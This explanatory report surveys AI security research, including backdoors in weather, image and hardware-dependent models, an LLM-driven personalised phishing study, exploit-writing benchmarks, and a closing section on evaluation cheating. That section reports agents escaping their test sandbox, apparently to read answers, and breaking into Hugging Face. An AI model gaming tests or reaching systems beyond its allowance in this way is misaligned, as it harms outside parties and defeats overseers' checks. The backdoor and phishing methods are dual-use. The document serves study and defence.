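Imgrund and colleagues discussed three other defences and found problems with each. A weather service could check every extreme forecast against a traditional physical simulation, but a forecast in which the attack had hidden a storm would not trigger a check. Training the model on manipulated data would be very expensive and might make it less accurate. Using only trusted sources would also reduce accuracy, and an attacker might still compromise one of them. They concluded that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data.

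### Images, chips and simulated computers

Other attacks from the group exploit parts of an AI system that people tend to overlook, such as the step that shrinks images. In 2020, Rieck and his colleagues published two papers on pictures that change when a computer shrinks them. One is about preventing these attacks, and the other is about using them to poison a model or give it a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on.

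Attackers can also use hardware to hide a backdoor. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) built a backdoor for a traffic-sign recognition system into a commercial AI chip, without changing the model or the software. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used unaltered chips. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders and so round them slightly differently. The team used these differences to tune an image classifier so that it classified a chosen picture one way on one processor and another way on a different processor. This worked in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every combination of model and processors.

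The newest target is the *world model*, which predicts what an AI agent's next action would do, so the agent can check a command before running it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on 700 short scripts designed to mislead them. The better one predicted the exact output for 48% of the scripts, but for only 5% of those that depended on outside conditions, such as the state of a network.

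### Should researchers publish attacks?

One objection to this research is that it helps criminals. Anyone can use Joern for free, and the group has published its code for the weather attack, the hardware-triggered backdoors and the world-model tests. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2014. Half of the 18 kernel flaws they found were of types already common in 2012, and they noted that attackers could also find new flaws by modelling old ones. Defenders also have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

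The rationale in the MALFOY documents is that, without research on attacks, defenders are always catching up. According to CORDIS, the project strengthens security "despite its offensive nature" because it shows what modern attacks could look like and leads to new protection. Möller and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out misuse of their backdoors, but say that publishing defences as well reduces the risk.

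This answer is stronger when someone can fix the problem. The kernel study is the best evidence for it, since the developers repaired flaws that attackers could otherwise have found first. The hardware-triggered backdoors also have a simple remedy, as a single step of extra training on clean data left at most 6% of them working.

The weather attack has no such remedy. Imgrund and colleagues notified GenCast's developers, but the paper mainly gives weather services a warning. That warning may still be valuable, because the services were only beginning to adopt AI models in 2025. Imgrund and colleagues thought the attack was probably beyond ordinary criminals but promising for a state. A state with its own satellites and experts could probably have devised something similar on its own, so publication seems more likely to have helped defenders than attackers. This is a judgement, because the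 studies count flaws found and attacks that work in the laboratory but don't measure how often criminals have used the results.

A second objection is that attackers in laboratory studies have access that real attackers usually lack. The weather study assumes that the attacker knows the model completely, which is reasonable because developers have published most of the leading models. Without that knowledge, an attacker might need 1,000 trial forecasts, which would take about 500 days at one every twelve hours.

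The assumption about the satellite is more doubtful. Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished grid, while a real attacker could change only the measurements that go into it and would have to keep doing so as new forecasts replaced old ones. They reply that their limits on the noise were strict, and that future AI systems will probably take in raw measurements, which would make the attack easier. The study is strong evidence that GenCast is fragile, but its evidence that one satellite is enough to exploit it will remain weaker until somebody runs the attack through a real assimilation system.

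The hardware attacks require access to the supply chain. Warnecke and colleagues' attacker has to alter a chip, while Möller and colleagues' attacker has to supply the model and know which processors the victim uses. The second attack is easier to imagine because many organisations download models from public platforms. But its attacker must choose the target pictures in advance, and the method became ineffective with more than four.

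*False Prophets* assumes the least about the attacker. A free language model wrote all the test scripts, to imitate an attacker with little money, although the attacker must still get a script to the agent. The study reports failure in up to 95% of cases, but this figure counts every prediction that does not exactly match the real output, including harmless mismatches. The better model was right 91% of the time about a script's exit code, which normally indicates whether the script succeeded. A wrong prediction becomes an attack only if the agent relies on it and the real command does damage.

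## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

In May 2026, Rieck thought that AI gave attackers a modest advantage for now, and that software would probably become safer once developers had fixed the flaws AI was exposing. This forecast is plausible for software but less convincing for phishing, where his own group measured a clear benefit to attackers and the flaw is people's trust in believable emails.

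### Rieck's forecast

Rieck gave his view at a press briefing on 13 May, which Science Media Center Germany published as *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026). The other speakers were Thorsten Holz, now a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and Jonas Geiping, who studies the safety of AI models in Tübingen. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had recently withheld versions of their newest models from the public because the models were so good at finding vulnerabilities.

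Rieck's main point was that the vulnerabilities are already in the software because people put them there, and each one found is potentially one fewer. If the next model finds 500 more and everyone is shocked, those 500 existed the day before, and intelligence services may already have known about some of them. He therefore considers finding flaws good, though he admitted that it matters who finds them.

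He was more concerned that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can also write exploits. Defenders don't obviously need exploits, so this helps attackers. But an exploit also proves that a reported flaw is real, which helps whoever has to fix it. He expected people to find and exploit flaws faster, and probably repair them faster too. He didn't think the attackers' advantage was so large that everyone had to change completely. Defenders had to survive "this wave of new vulnerabilities", and afterwards systems would probably be safer.

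Rieck said that any company can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to find the flaws in its own software. He was responding to the common worry that these models will let anyone become a hacker. He wanted more pressure on software makers to find their flaws this way, and he thought they should pay for it themselves. If he founded a bus company and its buses kept having accidents, he said, it would be crazy for the state to make the buses safer, because safety is part of the cost of the business. He declined to say whether software makers should be legally liable for flaws.

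His forecast had large uncertainties. No model can find every possible vulnerability, and he said he could prove this. He didn't give the proof, but a classic result in computer science shows that no program can correctly predict the behaviour of all other programs. It's unclear whether AI could still find nearly all the flaws that matter in practice.

Rieck said the "great unknown" is how much future software AI will write. He could imagine AI writing 99% of it in five or ten years, with AI also searching that code for flaws. He did not know whether people would then lose control of their software or find it easier to correct a model than to correct human programmers.

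He was more pessimistic about Europe, which he thought could not keep up with the United States through clever ideas alone. In his view, neither governments nor companies seemed to understand how much money it would take. He gave the example of Aleph Alpha, a partner in his AIGENCY project. He recalled that it had about 500 million, perhaps a tenth or a twentieth of what an American company has, and that it had stopped trying to build its own large models from scratch.

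None of the titles on Rieck's publication list since 2015 concerns AI alignment or catastrophic risk, and he raised neither subject at the briefing.

### How often can AI exploit a known flaw?

The size of the attackers' advantage depends partly on how well models write exploits, which Holz and his colleagues had just measured. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. According to Holz, a person needs days or weeks to exploit a flaw in Chrome or the kernel.

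In each task, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then run code with privileges it should not have, and prove this by reading a secret value. A second AI agent checks that the first used the intended flaw. The researchers first switched off the target's standard defences, such as placing a program's data at random positions in memory. They then switched these defences on and repeated the solved tasks.

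| Model | Solved within two hours, defences off | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 |

The best model therefore exploited 17% of the flaws, and 5% when the target had its normal defences. This is consistent with a modest advantage, but the count understates what the models could do. Mythos Preview reached the secret value in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, by exploiting a different flaw from the one they were given. Two hours was also too short for Mythos Preview, which was still solving new tasks when the researchers allowed it six. The only other model given six hours, Claude Opus 4.6, made almost no progress after the first half hour.

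The task was also easier than a real attack because somebody had already found the flaw and the researchers had special access to models without the usual safety filters. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task.

Two other benchmarks suggest that gaining control of a program is much harder than crashing it. In *ExploitBench* (2026), Mythos Preview was able to run its own code through 18 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the publicly available models got stuck at earlier stages. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (September 2026), which covers 45 tasks on Linux and Windows, the agents often triggered the flaw and crashed the system but failed to gain control of the kernel.

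Rapid progress is a better reason to doubt that the advantage will stay modest. GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4. Holz said that six or twelve months earlier he would have thought it almost inconceivable for a model to exploit a browser or kernel flaw automatically.

### How long, and at what cost?

Holz agreed with Rieck that AI would change both attack and defence. He expected a difficult transition of one to three years, because organisations must learn to handle a flood of newly found flaws, write the fixes and install them. He would not predict what comes after, since a model might produce a new kind of attack or defence. He also expected open-weight models to catch up with the leading ones within six months to a year. Geiping thought it might take only four to six months.

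Some evidence already suggests that the repairs can keep pace. Holz said Mythos had found about 270 vulnerabilities in software from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla had fixed them within weeks. Geiping said the volunteers who maintain cURL and the video library FFmpeg had also confirmed real flaws, though he added that AI companies like to overcount.

But Mozilla had Anthropic's help, and Geiping was worried about those who can't afford the best models. He suggested that every company might in future have to run the most expensive model on its own software for months before attackers get access to it. A website built by a cheap AI system could remain insecure simply because an attacker has more computing power. He feared that small European firms would end up buying all their software from companies like Microsoft.

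This is a problem for Rieck's bus comparison, because a software company's security costs would depend on how much its attackers spend, whereas a bus company can buy good brakes and know roughly what safety costs. The sums are still small. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task in the benchmark, including failures, or roughly $260 per working exploit. But defenders may have to pay for several models, because different models succeed on different flaws. Holz nevertheless agreed with Rieck that companies should bear the cost and that the state should only set rules.

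### Personalised phishing

Rieck also told the briefing that his group had almost tripled the click rate of phishing emails by personalising them with open-weight models. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) published the study in August as *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, Rieck's former university, as part of the university's security training.

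Their system started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address and downloaded the top five pages. Llama 3.2 extracted the facts about the person, DeepSeek-R1 turned them into a profile, and Phi-4 chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. The models were small and ran on the researchers' own hardware, although the team had trained Phi-4 for the task on examples written by GPT-4o. For comparison, a senior researcher personalised 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

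| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The "almost tripled" figure compares personalised emails with generic ones written by AI. The factor of 2.4 in BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* compares them with generic emails written by a person. Both figures probably exaggerate the effect of personalisation, because the personalised emails went only to people with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any.

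Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people about whom public information was available. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 (5.9%) got a click. For AI-personalised emails that arrived, the rate was 10.4% (the published 10.0% also counts emails that never arrived). On this fairer comparison, personalisation did not quite double the click rate.

Even this may not be entirely due to the personal details. The generic emails were about a password reset or a staff survey, while the personalised ones offered things like conference invitations and research collaborations, which may be more tempting. Among the people with the most public information, personalisation made hardly any difference (6.3% against 5.5%). Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details when given a long profile.

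Other parts of the design probably made the attack look weaker than it would be in practice. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the emails came from small models, when stronger ones might write better emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested 101 people and found that 54% clicked in response to fully automated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% in the control group. An earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, appeared in December 2024, so the result does not depend on the latest models. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the researcher's large lead over AI in Braunschweig was due more to the small models than to any lasting human advantage.

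The strongest finding is that the system produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or three cents each, while writing 100 by hand took nearly twelve hours. The university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 system-written emails the team ran through it.

Rieck's argument that each discovery leaves one fewer flaw does not apply here, because people will keep trusting well-written emails. Czybik and colleagues therefore prioritize limiting the damage after a click, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and giving each account as few rights as possible. They expect the threat to grow as models improve.

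### Can language models recognise vulnerable code?

Eight months before the briefing, Rieck's group was much less impressed by AI's ability to find flaws. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) compared language models with 23 simple measurements of a function's code, such as the number of loops, local variables or memory allocations. They drew the test data from a collection of 224,533 functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable.

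They scored each method by F1, which combines *precision* (P), the share of reported functions that are vulnerable, and *recall* (R), the share of vulnerable functions that the method reports.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Method | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 20.7 |
| 23 code measurements | 20.3 |
| PDBERT | 19.5 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 18.6 |
| LineVul | 18.5 |
| StarCoder 2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.8 |
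| GPT-4o | 5.3 |
| Random guessing | 4.4 |

Counting local variables alone achieved over 90% of the score obtained with all 23 measurements. Neural networks that worked on code graphs, which the team extracted with Joern, reached at most 17.8%. So the detailed representation that had helped human analysts find flaws in the Linux kernel gave these networks no advantage over simple counting.

Weissberg and colleagues then tested whether the language models were doing something like counting. They compared earlier and later versions of each function to see whether changes in the 23 measurements predicted changes in a model's verdict. The measurements explained 42% of the variation for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul, but almost none for the two larger models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2. Weissberg and colleagues suspected that the larger models relied on other simple features,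 because they scored no better. The evidence for shallow reasoning is therefore good for the smaller models but indirect for the larger ones.

Newer models have made the study's broader conclusion, that progress had stalled and that simply making models larger held little promise, out of date. By the following spring, Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems, as *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* notes. The task has also changed. Weissberg and colleagues' models had to judge one function in isolation, whereas an agent can read the rest of the program, run it and check whether a suspected flaw is real.

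### When agents attack the test

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., May 2026), a short article without experiments on which Rieck is the third of four authors, argues that an agent good enough to find vulnerabilities may also find them in the test used to evaluate it. For example, if an agent has to find a subtle flaw in a well-checked cryptographic library and the test runs on an average Linux computer, breaking out of the test environment and reading the answers may be easier than finding the flaw.

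The article concludes that the test environment must be more secure than the software under test, and that training a model to behave well is not enough protection. It recommends strict isolation and hidden marker values that an honest agent would never come across. Testers could also pay other agents to cheat, and if $10,000 worth of attempts fails to break the environment, it is probably secure enough.

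The article gives other reasons to distrust scores. Old flaws end up in training data, so a newer model may have memorized the answer. An agent can also write a faulty test program that crashes and get credit for a flaw in its own code. Results also vary between runs, so testers should repeat each task and report the worst outcomes along with the average. ExploitGym checks for one form of cheating, the use of a different flaw from the one assigned, but its results come from only one attempt per task.

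In July, agents attacked their test environment during a run of ExploitGym. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, recounts that OpenAI was running the test on an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The agents broke out of OpenAI's isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison thought they were trying to steal the answers to the test. The independent evaluator METR (2026) later traced the incident to test runs that started on 7 July and described how agents came across an unauthorised message board and then joined the attack.

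According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the agents launched part of the attack from a system hosted by a second company, the cloud provider Modal. Modal said that nobody had compromised its platform, but that a customer had left a system open for anyone on the internet to run code on.

These break-ins make the attackers' advantage look larger than Rieck suggested in May. He was discussing models that help a person attack, and two months later agents broke into a real company without anyone asking them to. But SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* judged that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy but not in its methods. It recommended the familiar measures of isolating whatever runs code and watching the credentials that turn a small intrusion into a large one. This supports Rieck's view that defenders don't have to change everything, though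 they will have to react faster.

The open system at Modal is a problem for the more hopeful half of Rieck's forecast. Somebody had set it up wrongly, and people will keep making such mistakes however many flaws developers remove from software. Willison drew another lesson, that unequal access to the best models is making software harder to secure. Rieck's answer to unequal access was that companies can use open-weight models, but the only one in the ExploitGym results solved 4 of 898 tasks. Until such models catch up, his forecast depends on the leading AI companies giving defenders access to their best models before attackers get something similar.
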